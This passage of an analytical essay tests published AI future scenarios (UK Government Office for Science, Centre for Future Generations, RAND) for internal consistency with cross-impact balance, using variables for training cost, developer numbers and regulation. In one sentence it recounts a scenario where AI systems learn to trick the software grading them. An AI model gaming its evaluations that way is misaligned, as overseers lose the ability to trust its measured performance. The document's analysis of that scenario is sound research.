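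The result can depend on which variable changes first. At C1-A1-R1, training is expensive and one durable leader operates under disclosure rules. The other assumptions support neither the single leader nor the disclosure rules. If both change together, the process ends at C1-A2-R2, with a few licensed developers. If regulation changes first, it ends at C1-A1-R2, where the single leader remains because licensing protects it from newcomers.

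Weimer-Jehle describes several rules for the order in which variables move, including least supported first and fastest first. All the rules lead to the same set of consistent combinations, but which one a given starting point reaches may depend on the rule. For AI, the fastest-first rule seems the most realistic, since companies can enter a market in months while laws usually take years. It also partly answers the earlier objection that the usual procedure moves everything at the same pace.

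If each change undoes the support for another, succession can return to where it began and repeat without ever settling. The grid as scored here has no such cycles, but adding a fourth variable creates one, as shown below.

### Testing the scores on known cases

The consistency matrix allowed all four combinations that might describe December 2026. Only one, C2-A3-R1, is among the five here, so the scores fit the present only if followers need little compute and there are more than ten frontier developers. Both are close calls.

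May 2026 is a harder test. Epoch AI's index then showed at least eight developers within 12 months of the frontier, which suggests "a few" (A2). Regulation was closest to disclosure only (R1), and compute was either C1 or C2. The world was therefore probably at C1-A2-R1 or C2-A2-R1, but the scores rule out both.

Rejecting C2-A2-R1 is not a serious mistake. It fails by a single point, and a consistent combination is one that would last, while the real world may be in a temporary one. Succession leads from C2-A2-R1 to many developers, and the count went from eight to probably eleven by December. This supports the scores only weakly, because the change is small and the later count partly reflects newly measured models.

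C1-A2-R1 is a bigger problem because it fails by three points. According to the scores, a world with expensive training and few developers should move to licensing or an international limit. Yet frontier training has been expensive for several years, and none of the rules described earlier requires permission to train. The analyst should say in advance how many years the move ought to take. Otherwise, the analyst could defend any score against any evidence by saying that the change is still coming.

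The error is probably in the effect of C1 on regulation, scored as −2, +1, +1. Expensive training makes licensing easier to enforce, but the scores also depend on the assumption that a state that can regulate will do so. If C1 has no effect on regulation, its three scores become zero, and the balance for regulation in C1-A2-R1 becomes 0, 0, 0. Disclosure then ties with the alternatives, so the combination is consistent. The other five combinations remain consistent, for a total of six.

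Gordon recommends changing uncertain judgements one at a time to see which of them matter. The same can be done with whole groups of scores:

| Change to the scores | Consistent combinations | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | |
| C1 has no effect on regulation | 6 | Adds C1-A2-R1 |
| The number of developers has no effect on regulation | 5 | None |
| Regulation has no effect on the number of developers | 6 | Adds C2-A2-R1 |

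Experts' judgment on whether many developers make licensing harder would not change the list of consistent combinations, so they should spend their time on C1 instead.

Testing scores against real cases dates back to the method's first uses. According to Schindler, one of Gordon and Hayward's first two applications was to a past event, the American decision to deploy Minuteman missiles. But Gordon and Hayward supplied the estimates themselves and knew how the decision had turned out, so a good fit would have been weak evidence for the method.

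The same danger exists here because the grid has 36 scores that could differ from zero and only a handful of known cases, so an analyst could adjust the scores until every case fitted. Having people score the influences before they see which combinations survive is safer, as is including cases from other industries. Nuclear power plants, for example, are expensive, easy to find and licensed almost everywhere, which supports the original C1 scores. Together with the AI case, this suggests that visibility makes licensing possible but something else determines whether it happens.

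AI systems can now supply scores too. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) combines simulated experts with many random simulations of the period from 2025 to 2050, partly to test whether consistent scenarios hold up when the world departs from the scores. Such simulations can reveal that a scenario depends on small differences, but they are less likely to expose an assumption all the experts share, such as the belief that governments regulate what they can see. One limit Weimer-Jehle lists is that the method studies people's mental models of reality rather than reality itself.

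### Political will as a missing variable

Setting the C1 scores to zero lets the recent past back in, but it leaves no reason for a state to choose one kind of regulation over another when training is expensive and developers are few. All three values simply tie. Political will could supply the reason. Suppose a fourth variable has two values, weak and strong. Weak will affects regulation by +2, −1, −1, and strong will by −2, +1, +1. It has no effect on developers, nothing acts on it, and C1 still has no effect on regulation. Nine of the 54 combinations are then consistent:

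| | Weak political will | Strong political will |
|---|---|---|
| **C1: costly to lead and to follow** | C1-A2-R1 | C1-A1-R2, C1-A2-R2, C1-A2-R3 |
| **C2: costly to lead, cheap to follow** | C2-A3-R1 | C2-A2-R2, C2-A3-R1 |
| **C3: cheap to lead** | C3-A3-R1 | C3-A3-R1 |

Licensing depends on political will only when training is expensive. If training is cheap, the state cannot license developers because it cannot find them.

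In the middle row, where following is cheap and political will is strong, there are two stable outcomes: a few licensed developers, or many developers under disclosure rules. Suppose the world starts from C2-A2-R1, one of the two likely descriptions of May 2026, and political will becomes strong. The process ends with a few licensed developers if the state introduces licensing before more developers enter, and with many developers under disclosure rules if they enter first. If both change at once, the calculation cycles: many developers face a new licensing law, the law reduces their number while their number undermines the law, and the calculation returns to its starting point.

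These results depend on invented scores, and a more realistic model would let events affect political will. An accident might strengthen it, and lobbying by a dominant developer might weaken it. Analysts would also have to define "strong" political will by something other than the passing of a licensing law, such as public opinion or government spending on enforcement. Otherwise the new variable would only restate the regulation it is meant to explain.

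## How published AI scenario sets were checked

Britain's Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, both looked for contradictions while building their AI scenarios, but neither tested how compute needs fit with the number of developers. The Government Office for Science had combined the two in a single variable when it ran its test, and the think tank had no variable for compute.

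The first British set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), dates from 2023. The Office replaced it in June 2026.

| Scenario set | Variables | Combinations | Pairs of values | Left after elimination | Published scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | 5 with two values | 32 | 40 | 13 | 5 |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | 6 with five values | 15,625 | 375 | No elimination reported | 5 |
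| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | 9 with two values | 512 | 144 | 210, if its four published exclusions were the only ones | 5, each with two endings |

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

In 2023 the British team consulted more than 70 experts and grouped 27 uncertain factors into five variables: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For each variable it described two extreme outcomes for 2030. It then tested every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these to help choose five that were diverse and interesting.

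The methodology chapter doesn't list the 19 deleted combinations or the pairs of values that ruled them out. If the team considered only pairs, it must have excluded at least four of the 40, because each exclusion deletes eight combinations and no set of three deletes exactly 19. Four are enough if they form a chain, with each pair sharing a value with the next. A few judgements may therefore have decided most of the outcome, but a reader who disagrees with one cannot tell which scenarios it removed.

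The Government Office for Science reports which outcomes the experts thought went together best. The experts associated controlled access, where a few large companies own the best systems, with higher capability, wider use and more global cooperation. They associated open access with lower capability and less safety. The Office did not treat these tendencies as rules. One of its final scenarios, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", combines open access with very capable systems. Another, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", combines controlled access with little global cooperation.

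The Office also left out largely benign futures because it wanted every scenario to give policymakers a difficult problem. It told readers that better futures were still plausible. This is an exclusion for relevance, in which scenario writers drop a possible future because they consider it less useful. It does little harm as long as the explanation stays with the scenarios, but someone who sees only the five summaries could easily conclude that the experts expected AI to turn out badly. The 2026 update added a scenario called "Augmented Growth", partly to balance risks and opportunities.

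### An access axis with three claims in it

At the controlled end of the 2023 access axis, large technology companies own most systems, models need a lot of compute, and chips, data and algorithms are scarce. At the open end, start-ups and open-source developers are more common, models need less compute, and chips, data and algorithms are plentiful.

The axis therefore combines at least three variables: who builds the systems, how much compute they need, and how easily developers can get it. With two values each, these variables form eight combinations, but the axis allows only two. Separating them would have raised the total from 32 combinations to 128. Merging them removed 96 combinations before the elimination started, about five times as many as the elimination removed.

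Some of those 96 should have been assessed. On the grid of 27 combinations, expensive training with many developers and cheap training with only a few are both strained but not excluded. The British team could not assess either pair because its choice of axis had already ruled out both.

Two of the Office's own scenarios don't fit the axis. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", conflict disrupts the chip supply, and only the big laboratories can afford the chips that remain. Open-source developers therefore look for designs that need less compute. In the late 2020s they find one that puts them ahead, and the big laboratories take a few weeks to catch up. The scenario combines scarce chips, from the controlled end of the axis, with low compute needs and open development, from the other end.

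In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a shortage of data centres pushes up prices, and companies turn to narrower systems that need somewhat less compute. Smaller developers still can't afford enough, so the technology giants remain in control.

Both stories are believable, and they show why need and supply should be separate variables. A shortage can make even modest amounts of compute unaffordable, or it can drive people to find methods that need less compute. The Office described its two-ended axes as an unrealistic simplification and put the detail back when it wrote the narratives. It had already finished eliminating combinations by then, so its test did not cover the ones these two narratives use.

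### What changed in 2026

The update moved constraints on compute and data from the access axis to the capability axis, because the Government Office for Science saw a more direct correlation with capability. Scenario writers can now combine scarce compute with many competitors without contradicting the definition of an axis. But the capability axis now treats constraints and slow progress as one variable, with both at its lowest score. It has no separate score for a future in which chips are plentiful but researchers have run out of ideas, where building more data centres would do little good. A strong correlation between two factors is a good reason to examine how they relate, but scenario writers can't do that once the factors are merged.

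After feedback from peer reviewers, the Office split another bundle by separating job losses from adoption. A single axis would have hidden the difference between "Augmented Growth" and the fast-moving scenario "Take-Off", which both score 4 out of 5 for adoption but score 2 and 5 respectively for labour displacement. In "Augmented Growth", most workers direct teams of AI agents, while in "Take-Off", AI pushes unemployment above recession levels.

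The new axes give 15,625 combinations, too many for anyone to read, but judging 375 pairs of values would be feasible, and testing only the two ends of each axis would reduce that to 60. The Office describes the elimination only as part of the work in 2023. For the update, it reports reviewing the uncertain factors, rewriting the evidence, redrawing the axes, and testing the scenarios' content through workshops and peer review. It also says it used the same methodology as before, so staff may have repeated the elimination without reporting it.

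The published list of changes suggests that the old scenarios were mostly revised one by one. Four of the five new scenarios have a direct predecessor. "AI Wild West", for example, became "Open Frontier", and its capability score fell from 3 to 1. A scenario with six scores contains 15 pairs of scores, and changing one score changes five of them, so a scenario that passed in 2023 would need a third of its pairs checked again after a single change. The published scores are also not always consistent, since the list gives the slow-progress scenario, "Slow Burn", a 2 for access, while the scenario itself has a 3.

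An annex to the update serves some of the purpose of a cross-impact table, but with written reasons instead of scores. For each end of each axis, it lists outcomes on the other axes that tend to go with it and explains why. Several entries include exceptions. For example, very high costs may leave frontier development to the richest companies, but constraints severe enough to stall progress could let open-weight developers catch up. A single score would combine these opposite effects, so readers couldn't see both. Written reasons also let readers spot mistakes. The reason given for "lower global cooperation" is that lower compute needs would help open-source developers compete, which is not a reason to expect less cooperation.

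### Does "Open Frontier" hold together?

In the "Open Frontier" scenario, conflict disrupts supply chains, compute becomes scarce, and progress slows after 2028. Yet by 2030 many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones. This combination looks odd because scarce compute normally goes to whoever can pay most.

The exception in the annex could explain it. If the leaders stop advancing, followers only have to reach a fixed target, which gets cheaper every year as methods improve. Suppose the best system of 2028 took 10^27 FLOP to train. If the compute needed for the same capability falls 16-fold a year, the median estimate used earlier, a follower in 2030 would need about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Dozens of organisations could manage that even during a shortage, since it takes roughly 2,000 chips for three months and costs under $10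 million.

But the performance effect means that better methods also help leaders, so a chip shortage alone may not stop the frontier from moving. The "Open Frontier" narrative gives the conflict as the only thing holding leaders back, but the Office's general description of slow-progress futures adds the limits of current model designs and a lack of good data for specialised work. The explanation works when these obstacles are included.

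The followers also have to get their 2,000 chips. In the 2023 scenario with a chip shortage, only the big laboratories could afford the remaining supply. "Open Frontier" needs a milder shortage or one that hurts the leaders more than the followers. A conflict that cut off Taiwan's factories might hurt the leaders more, because American companies depend heavily on those factories, while export controls already keep many of the best chips from Chinese companies.

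"Slow Burn" has the same capability score as "Open Frontier" and also involves limited compute, but it scores 3 for distribution, while "Open Frontier" scores 5. One difference is that businesses in "Open Frontier" can't get enough compute to run the leading systems, so they choose lighter open-weight models, whereas a lack of compute doesn't hold back adoption in "Slow Burn". This shortage explains why open-weight developers win customers, but "Open Frontier" still needs the stalled frontier to explain why their models are nearly as good.

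A score of 4 would also fit the narrative better than the assigned 5. A 5 requires frontier systems that everyone can afford, but in the narrative, compute constraints limit the use of cutting-edge systems.

On the grid, "Open Frontier" comes closest to C2-A3-R1, in which matching the leaders is cheap, developers are many and regulation is light. That combination passed the consistency matrix with no strained pairs and was one of the five supported by the illustrative cross-impact scores. If the shortage also made matching the leaders expensive, the scenario would move to C1-A3-R1, and someone would have to fund more than ten developers. Investors would be unlikely to do so, because in this scenario frontier companies lose value and investment is cut back. "Open Frontier" therefore holds if the leaders stall for reasons that better methods cannot overcome, the methods for matching them keep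 getting cheaper, and followers can still buy a few thousand chips.

### What happens when policy is left out

Both British sets leave out British policy, so neither has an axis for regulation. Testing their axes in pairs therefore could not reveal that effective licensing conflicts with cheap training. The closest axis is global cooperation, where the highest score means that nations agree on shared standards for governing AI.

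A department can add the missing row itself, for example to test a licensing law for large training runs. In "Transformation Economy", another scenario from 2026, only two American companies have the money and compute to train the leading systems, and open-weight models are about 18 months behind. Any country that hosts such companies could easily find their training runs. In "Open Frontier", the law would have to cover runs on about 2,000 chips, and many of the developers would be in China. A stress test should reveal that the same law could work in the first scenario and fail in the second.

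It is hard to leave one country's policy out of a scenario completely. In "Augmented Growth", allies including Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance have set shared safety standards for the most capable systems. The scenario's high score for cooperation therefore depends partly on a British decision, although the Office says that its scenarios include no British intervention. A department testing whether Britain should join such an agreement would find that Britain has already joined one in this scenario.

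Other governments do act in the scenarios. In "Take-Off", the leading American companies merge into a partnership with the US government, and China nationalises its AI industry. A consistency check could test these policies against compute needs and the number of developers, but the grid would need a separate value for state ownership.

### Nine yes-or-no variables

The Centre for Future Generations narrowed 25 variables to nine, choosing those that mattered most for decisions and were as causally independent of each other as possible. The nine are economically useful AI agents, automated AI research, guardrails against misuse, scalable alignment, a narrow American lead over China, a clear front-runner, powerful open-weight models, an escalating US-China rivalry, and a multilateral safety agreement. "Scalable alignment" means a reliable way to make AI share its developer's goals even when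 humans can no longer judge its work.

Most definitions are precise enough for someone else to apply, and more exact than anything in the British axes. For example, automated AI research means that AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast, and a clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of its competitors. A reader can use these numbers to find problems that vaguer wording would have hidden.

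The Centre left chip supply out of the final nine variables. It classified chip supply as "upstream", meaning that it matters mainly through its effect on other variables, in this case whether AI research becomes automated. That is a reasonable way to keep the list short, but the elimination therefore could not test whether expensive training fits with many developers. Compute is a background assumption in the full narratives, which appear in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). In "Big AI", the billions needed for training keep newcomers out, while in "The Plateau" people can run small, cheap models locally.

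The Centre later estimated the largest training run in each scenario, with initial growth ranging from 2.5-fold a year in "The Plateau" to 3.5-fold in "Take-off". It based these figures on the narratives, so the two were unlikely to contradict each other. It also compared the figures with outside estimates of what chips and electricity would allow, which tests the scenarios against physical limits but not against each other's assumptions.

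One of the nine variables also combines compute with capability. An open-weight model counts as "powerful" if its training took more than 10^27 FLOP. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was trained with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold, so it would count as a "no" even though it nearly matched GPT-5. If the variable is meant to capture the danger of misuse, a definition based on capability would work better.

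### The four published exclusions

The team tested pairs and triplets of values instead of reading all 512 combinations. Including triplets was sensible because they can reveal three-way conflicts. The team published four exclusions with reasons, which fall into different categories.

| Excluded combination | The Centre's reason | Kind of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No scalable alignment, no automated AI research | Misalignment matters less when AI is less capable | Unwanted |
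| Clear front-runner, narrow American lead, no multilateral agreement | Companies lead development, so both kinds of lead cannot exist together | Contradictory, under one of two definitions |
| Powerful open-weight models, no large-scale misuse | Scenarios with misuse are more relevant to policy | Unwanted |
| Escalating rivalry, no automated AI research | States would not make AI a security priority without rapid gains | Implausible |

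The first exclusion bars any combination that lacks both scalable alignment and automated research, so every future without automated research must have scalable alignment. That rules out the world in which the Centre published its scenarios, which had neither. It also rules out "The Plateau" as written, because in that story progress stalls and AI systems still learn to trick the software that grades them. The Centre probably meant that alignment doesn't need separate scenarios when AI is weak. In that case, it should have merged the two alignment values for those futures, or added a value such as "not relevant", as Ritchey recommends.

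Whether the second exclusion is correct depends on what "narrow" means. The list of variables defines a narrow American lead as less than a year over China's best developer. An American front-runner is at least a year ahead of everyone, including China, so its lead can't be narrow. The explanation of the exclusion, however, describes a narrow lead as at least one year. This is almost certainly a mistake, because an American front-runner would then have a narrow lead, and the exclusion would remove a coherent future.

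Even the first definition leaves some gaps. A front-runner could be Chinese, European or an international consortium, which the Centre's definition allows. The American and Chinese developers could then be close to each other and both well behind. A multilateral agreement could create such a consortium, which may be why the exclusion applies only when there is no agreement. But a private European leader would need no agreement, so the excluded combination is contradictory only if the front-runner is American and merely implausible otherwise.

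The third exclusion removes futures in which people can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. The Centre for Future Generations says it dropped these futures to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because they were unlikely. But the choice could mislead a government that is deciding whether to ban open-weight models. Every scenario with powerful open weights would include large-scale misuse, so a ban would look better than it might in reality. The government also needs the harmless case, to see what benefits a ban would give up.

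The printed exclusion also contradicts its explanation. It rules out powerful open-weight models combined with guardrails that fail, which is the dangerous case the team wanted to keep. Reversing the exclusion would not fully solve the problem, because the guardrails variable covers only closed models and biological design tools, and strong guardrails on closed models don't prevent someone from misusing an open one. The team would have needed a separate variable for misuse to express what it meant.

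The fourth exclusion is an empirical judgement, and the Centre's own narrative casts doubt on it. In Özcan and colleagues' account of "Arms Race", both governments set up their AI projects in 2026, but progress accelerates dramatically only from late 2027. The rivalry therefore seems to escalate before AI has automated research. States can race towards a technology they only expect to work. The United States, for example, started its atomic bomb project before anyone knew for certain that a bomb would work. This pair should be rated as strained rather than excluded, with the condition that both governments believe automated research is coming.

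If these four exclusions were the only ones, 210 of the 512 combinations would remain under either reading of the exclusion about open weights. Excluding only the contradictory and implausible combinations would leave 336. The two exclusions of unwanted combinations therefore removed another 126 that the team had found no reason to think impossible or unlikely.

The team grouped what remained into about ten storylines, again partly by relevance to decisions, and revised them with feedback from 20 outside experts. The first version of "Arms Race" led to open conflict, but some of the experts thought the two powers might settle into a tense stalemate, so the published scenario has both endings. A matrix would not have revealed the second ending, because both can follow from the same nine values.

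### Can a front-runner coexist with powerful open weights?

The Centre for Future Generations says that powerful open-weight models limit how far ahead any one developer can get, but its four exclusions do not include the combination of a clear front-runner and powerful open-weight models.

Leaving this pair in was right, but it holds only if the best open-weight model stays at least a year behind the leader. Anyone can download an open-weight model and start from it, so the leader's advantage over its rivals can't be larger than its advantage over the best open model. There can be a clear front-runner if that model is 15 months behind, but not if it is three months behind. The Centre's threshold of 10^27 FLOP allows such a gap, because a model above it may still be far behind a leader whose training runs are now much larger. The leader might have released the open model itself, once it was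 more than a year old. The pair is therefore strained, and the scenario needs a reason for the open model to stay that far behind.

The narratives stay within this limit. In "Decentralised Mayhem", one of the endings of "The Plateau", the company FrontierAI makes a breakthrough with five times the compute of any earlier public model. Rivals hire away its researchers and learn its methods. Four months later, the open-weight company OmniAI releases a model that is about as good. FrontierAI has the best system for a while, but its lead never reaches a year.

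### Licensing in the narratives

The scenario "Diplomacy" tests the third assumption, regulation. In early 2029 the United States and China agree to ban open-source models trained with more than 10^27 FLOP, and the story mentions no later change to this limit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, by early 2031 developers can match a 2029 model at the limit with only 10^25 FLOP. The ban can therefore remain effective for two years only if methods improve much more slowly or the two governments keep lowering the limit.

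In one ending, "Licensed Utopia", an international treaty replaces this approach in 2031. Companies may develop models up to a capability limit, however much compute they use, and the treaty's members review the limit every year. A capability limit avoids the problem of an outdated compute threshold, but regulators have to find the developers in some other way. The treaty relies on audits and on-site inspections, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as the inspector.

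Inspections can work if there are few sites to inspect. Only a few companies obtain licences, because the process is bureaucratic, and those that do pay fees and a 25% tax. But licensing doesn't stop an unlicensed developer from training a model in secret. Özcan and colleagues describe a country outside the treaty that tries to steal a licensed company's model. Theft would make most sense if training an equivalent were expensive or if the necessary methods were secret, so the story fits C1 best. If training became cheap, the country could build its own model. "Licensed Utopia" should therefore state that frontier training remains expensive or that its methods stay secret, and explain how this could remain true while millions of AI researchers are looking for better methods.

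The story does explain how licensing and the number of developers affect each other. Only a few companies led the field before the treaty, and the licensing process then keeps newcomers out. Many people in the scenario worry about the power this gives the licensed firms. A reader can therefore infer that if the treaty collapsed, the number of developers might grow, but only if training had become affordable.

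### Larger grids and a different method

*Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2023) uses 13 variables with 43 values in total. If the values are spread as evenly as possible across the variables, they form about 5 million combinations and 852 pairs. This set is far more detailed than the British or Brussels sets, which leaves more room to keep separate claims in separate variables but also makes checking the pairs more necessary.

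The three researchers also asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of developments. These ratings help show which developments deserve attention, but not whether two developments can occur together.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, builds its eight futures around whether development is centralised or decentralised. This makes the futures easy to compare and draws attention to who would gain power. It also makes the number of developers the central variable, whereas the British and Brussels sets treat it as one of several.

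Anyone checking the eight futures against compute needs has to add them as a variable. If training is cheap, a future can only be centralised if something keeps other developers out. That obstacle depends on whether "centralised" means one company, one government project or an alliance of states. A company could keep its methods secret and an alliance could control the supply of chips, but a single government would have to worry about every capable developer outside its borders.

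## What evidence there is that checking improves scenarios

Checking finds contradictions, as well as coherent futures that scenario writers overlooked. There is weaker evidence that contradictions put readers off, and weaker still that checked scenarios come closer to what later happens. These are separate claims, because every reader may miss a contradiction, and a set of scenarios with no contradictions can still leave out what actually happens.

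### The climate panel's emissions scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The scenarios follow four storylines. In A1, the economy grows fast and regions become more alike. In A2, the world is divided and its population grows. In B1, the world cooperates on sustainability, while in B2 the efforts towards it are local. The A1 scenarios are grouped further by energy source. One group relies on fossil fuels, and another, A1T, moves away from them. The report calls all the scenarios "equally sound" in a footnote.

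In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) scored the IPCC's published storylines for consistency. They used cross-impact balance, a method that accepts a combination only if its values support one another. They also built and ranked a very large number of other combinations from the same kinds of assumptions, which let them look for coherent futures that the IPCC had left out.

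The four storylines varied widely in consistency. The set also underrepresented one type of future, in which development is highly carbon-intensive.

Schweizer's *Energy Fellowship Report* gives more detail on an earlier version of the analysis, from a dissertation completed in 2010. Some of the IPCC's scenarios described self-reinforcing trends, while others described unstable conditions that would soon change. A1T, a low-emission scenario, became much more consistent when Schweizer assumed that global environmental policy had a stronger influence on energy systems. The scenario therefore depended on a political force that the scenarios did not treat as a variable, much as licensing in the grid of 27 turned out to depend on political will. Schweizer recommended adding energy and emissions policy explicitly.

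Highly carbon-intensive futures, some with emissions that might exceed anything in the IPCC's set, were perfectly consistent, and they stayed consistent when Schweizer changed the underlying judgements. That makes the finding about missing futures more secure than the finding about A1T, whose score changed with a single judgement about policy. A low score doesn't make a scenario impossible. An unstable scenario may describe one decade well, though it describes a whole century poorly.

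The way governments approved the scenarios may have contributed to the gap. At a meeting in Kathmandu in March 2000, they merged the coal-heavy and oil-and-gas groups of A1 scenarios into one fossil-intensive group. But they also chose an illustrative scenario from the merged group, which made it easier to find and use. The merger cannot fully explain the gap if some of the consistent futures had higher emissions than any the IPCC discussed.

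### Checking scenarios while writing them

Schweizer and Kriegler tested the IPCC's scenarios after they were finished, whereas Kosow (2016), in *The best of both worlds?*, followed two projects that used cross-impact balance while writing their scenarios. One was a demonstration for the German Environment Agency, which needed a common set of social and economic assumptions for several environmental models of Germany in 2030. The other produced scenarios of water management in Lima in 2040 and fed them into a computer simulation of the city's water system. Kosow observed both projects, read their documents and drew on 32 interviews with participants and outsiders.

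Kosow looked at consistency and traceability, meaning whether someone can follow how the scenarios came about. People in both projects could easily see which future developments the scenarios assumed, but found it much harder to see how those developments were supposed to influence one another, why each scenario combined the values it did, and why the project chose this set of scenarios. Outsiders and people who did not know the method had the most trouble. Even members of the groups that built the scenarios understood the method only roughly.

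Internal consistency was high in both projects, but Kosow measured it by cross-impact balance's own standard. Anyone who applies the method correctly will meet that standard, so the result is weak evidence about whether the scenarios contain contradictions that the scores don't capture.

In Lima, the team deliberately abandoned the calculated structure of one of its four scenarios at the end, to keep the scenario group's support for the set. The written stories and the numbers in the simulation also agreed mostly on the surface. The team had only partly compared the assumptions behind the two and never fully reconciled them. Water management could therefore improve in both a story and the simulation, but for different reasons.

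This is a practical warning for AI scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations estimated training compute after it had written its narratives, and the British team put detail back into its scenarios after eliminating combinations. Checking only the skeleton would miss these later additions. The easiest remedy is to check the finished text against the matrix again, but people seem to skip such steps. Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020), in *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, compared 16 exercises that joined stories to energy models. They noted that experts often recommend revising the stories after the model has run, but that teams rarely do it.

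The same review collects statements about cross-impact balance from 13 reports and sorts them into seven kinds of promise and seven kinds of challenge. The statements are useful to anyone planning a project, but they are weak evidence of benefit because they come mostly from people who chose the method, and one of the reviewers invented it.

### What readers find plausible

*Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, by Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, separates plausibility from consistency, probability and desirability. This distinction matters here because a reader can find a scenario believable without having compared its assumptions. If contradictions did make readers distrust scenarios, that alone would make checking worthwhile.

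Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios?!*, asks why people who had no part in writing a scenario take it seriously or dismiss it. Drawing on philosophy, psychology, linguistics and the theory of narrative, the article proposes that perceived plausibility depends on:

- how the scenario tells its story and how its parts fit together,
- how credible the reader finds its sources and methods,
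- the reader's own worldview and style of thinking.

A consistency check directly changes only how well the parts of a scenario fit together. It might also help if readers trust a scenario more because its writers used a systematic method. But those readers would be responding to the mention of a method, so a careless check would impress them as much as a careful one. Schmidt-Scheele adds that a scenario must be plausible for people to use it, but that plausibility alone isn't enough.

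Schmidt-Scheele then tested key hypotheses in an experiment and reported quantitative and qualitative findings in *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (2020). The resulting map of what readers look for includes differences between scenario methods, so how plausible a scenario seems depends partly on the method behind it. This complicates any comparison between checked and unchecked scenarios. If readers prefer the checked ones, they may be reacting to a table of scores or a different style of writing. An experimenter would have to present both kinds in the same form to find out.

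Outside the laboratory, readers seem to rely heavily on who published a scenario. Braunreiter et al. (2023) studied the Swiss energy industry in *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status quo* and found that utility executives often use only a few of the many available scenarios. They choose partly by how familiar they are with the publisher and its style of reporting, because the models behind the scenarios are too complex to assess. An executive who picks scenarios this way is unlikely to reject one because two of its assumptions conflict.

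Similarly, most of the scenario builders Kosow interviewed gave little thought to consistency and traceability, which were the researcher's concepts. It also remains open whether ordinary readers would see a combination that passes a formal test as consistent.

Psychologists have found that how plausible events seem depends on how they are linked. In the experiments in *What plausibly affects plausibility*, people rated pairs of sentences describing events, and their ratings changed with the kind of inference needed to connect the two sentences. In a further study, Connell (2004) asked people to make causal or temporal connections between unrelated events, to see whether this changed their judgment of a scenario that people would normally reject.

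In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how far a causal story can mislead. They questioned 115 professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

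That cannot be right, because every future with both events is also a future with a suspension:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplies a reason for the suspension, which makes the story easier to imagine, but each added detail must also come true.

The two events in this example don't contradict each other, so the experiment doesn't directly show that people overlook contradictions, but it makes it easy to understand why they might. For example, it is easier to believe that one company leads for years despite cheap imitators if the company has a secret training method, because the secret explains the lead. But secrecy also makes copying expensive, which contradicts the assumption that imitators are cheap. A reader absorbed in the plot may not notice this, while someone filling in a matrix has to look at the two assumptions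 side by side, without the plot.

Checking is more valuable if readers miss contradictions and act on the scenario anyway. If readers spotted them quickly, writers would soon hear about the errors.

### Do checked scenarios come closer to what happens?

Scenario writers usually say they are not making predictions, so a single scenario doesn't count as a failure if it doesn't come true. A set of scenarios can still be judged by whether any of them resembles what happened.

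Old scenarios are easy to find, so they can be compared with what happened later. The Tyndall Centre (2026), a British climate research centre, did this for more than 80 UK energy scenarios from 2000 to 2009, and also examined how institutions, methods and politics shape such scenarios. A similar comparison could test consistency checking if it included enough scenarios that had been checked and enough that had not. The two groups would have to be alike in other ways, because a team that can afford a formal check probably also has better data and more staff.

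Schweizer's dissertation comes closest to showing that checking improves scenarios. The consistent, carbon-intensive scenarios missing from the IPCC's set resembled real emissions, which had been tracking the highest rates the panel considered. Schweizer describes the analysis as having anticipated those observations. But the dissertation was completed in 2010 and cites papers from 2006 to 2008 for them, so the scores may reflect knowledge of the trend. Global emissions also grew more slowly in the 2010s than in the 2000s, and a few years of agreement are weak support for a scenario that runs to 2100.

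A second study in the dissertation is about the range of futures that forecasters consider. Schweizer listed reasons why American electricity demand in 2050 might be very high or very low. Widespread plug-in hybrid cars could add about 40% to a simple projection of past trends, more air conditioning about 10%, and heat pumps about 8%. In the low case, greater efficiency could cut expected demand by 40%. The resulting range was much wider than in the US government's energy outlooks of 2008 and 2009. A wider range is more likely to include the actual outcome but is less useful for planning, so width alone doesn't make a set of scenarios better.

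If the real future turns out to be among the combinations a check kept, that is only weak evidence that the check works. The consistency matrix for the grid of compute, developers and regulation keeps 16 of 27 combinations. If all 27 were equally likely, a worthless check that deleted 11 at random would still keep the real future 59% of the time, while a perfect check would always keep it. One success therefore multiplies the odds that the check is perfect rather than worthless by only 27 ÷ 16, or about 1.7. Five successes on five unrelated grids would multiply them by about 14.

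A success counts for more when the method is stricter, but a stricter method is also more likely to fail. The illustrative cross-impact scores keep five of the 27 combinations, so one success would count for 27 ÷ 5, or 5.4. The grid's fit with December 2026 isn't evidence for either method, because the verdicts and scores were set with knowledge of the present.

A proper test would give two groups of writers the same material and have only one group check its scenarios for contradictions. Both groups would publish the same number of scenarios, because a larger set covers more possible futures. Years later, judges who didn't know which group had written which set would decide which one contained the scenario closest to what had happened. The groups would have to repeat this for many topics.

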